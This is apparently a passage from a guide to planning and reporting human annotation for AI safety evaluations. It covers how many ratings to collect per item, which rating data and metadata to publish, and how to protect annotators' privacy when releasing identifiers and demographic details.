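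Given the pilot's variances, if writing a test conversation costs as much as nine ratings, the best K is about 5 ratings per conversation. When experts spend hours writing each case, several ratings per case are worth paying for even if the developer wants only an average.

Developers can also collect more ratings for items that are likely to divide people. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) estimates that about 10% of the items in the safety datasets it examined would probably be labelled safe without annotators from the right cultures. Language models could not reliably replace those annotators, but fine-tuned ones could help find items that cultures disagree on. Developers who collect extra ratings for such items should weight the results so that these items don't count for more in the average.

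Free software makes the planning easier. Korn and Welty have released their simulator, and *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) provides a toolkit for calculating how large an evaluation must be to detect a given difference.

### What to publish

Other people can repeat these calculations only if the developer publishes the data behind them.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
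|---|---|
| Every individual rating, with an anonymous identifier that stays the same for each annotator | Estimate strictness, resample the annotators and leave one out |
| N, K and R, with the number of ratings from each annotator | See whether a few people did most of the work |
| Agreement, with its interval and the name of the coefficient | Judge how far another annotator's labels might differ |
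| Dropped items, their ratings and the reason for dropping them | Recalculate agreement and scores without the filter |
| The calibration set, with the human labels, the judge's labels and the judge's version | Correct the judge's score and check its errors on each type of item |
| The guidelines, and whether the claim covers only these annotators or a wider population | Repeat the labelling and choose the right error bars |

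Papers have often omitted even basic counts of annotators. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 200 papers that applied machine learning in various fields. Of the 45 that used original human labels, 29 did not give the total number of annotators and 31 did not give the number per item. The newer reviews of language research found better reporting, but they covered a different kind of paper.

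Annotator identifiers must refer to people to be useful. Saakyan and colleagues found that one of the eight datasets they analysed, NLPositionality, identifies sessions rather than people. If the same person can appear under two identifiers, nobody can measure how strict that person is.

Linking all of a person's judgments also creates a privacy risk, especially if the data include personal details. CREHate, another of the eight datasets, covers about 1,000 annotators and reports their nationality, age, gender, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation. Five nationalities, five age bands, five ethnic groups, two genders, four levels of education and three orientations would give 3,000 combinations, and many annotators would be the only person with theirs. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could look up what the colleague considers hateful. Homan and colleagues ignored information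 about annotators in their analysis, partly to "minimize risk".

Developers can reduce the danger by creating new random identifiers for each dataset instead of reusing account numbers from a crowdsourcing site. They can also publish age and education in broad bands, merge very small groups, and share sensitive details only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. These steps work less well for a small pool of annotators. If three colleagues labelled everything and the paper thanks them by name, co-workers may recognise each of them from their answers. Developers should therefore ask annotators before the work begins whether their individual ratings may be released.
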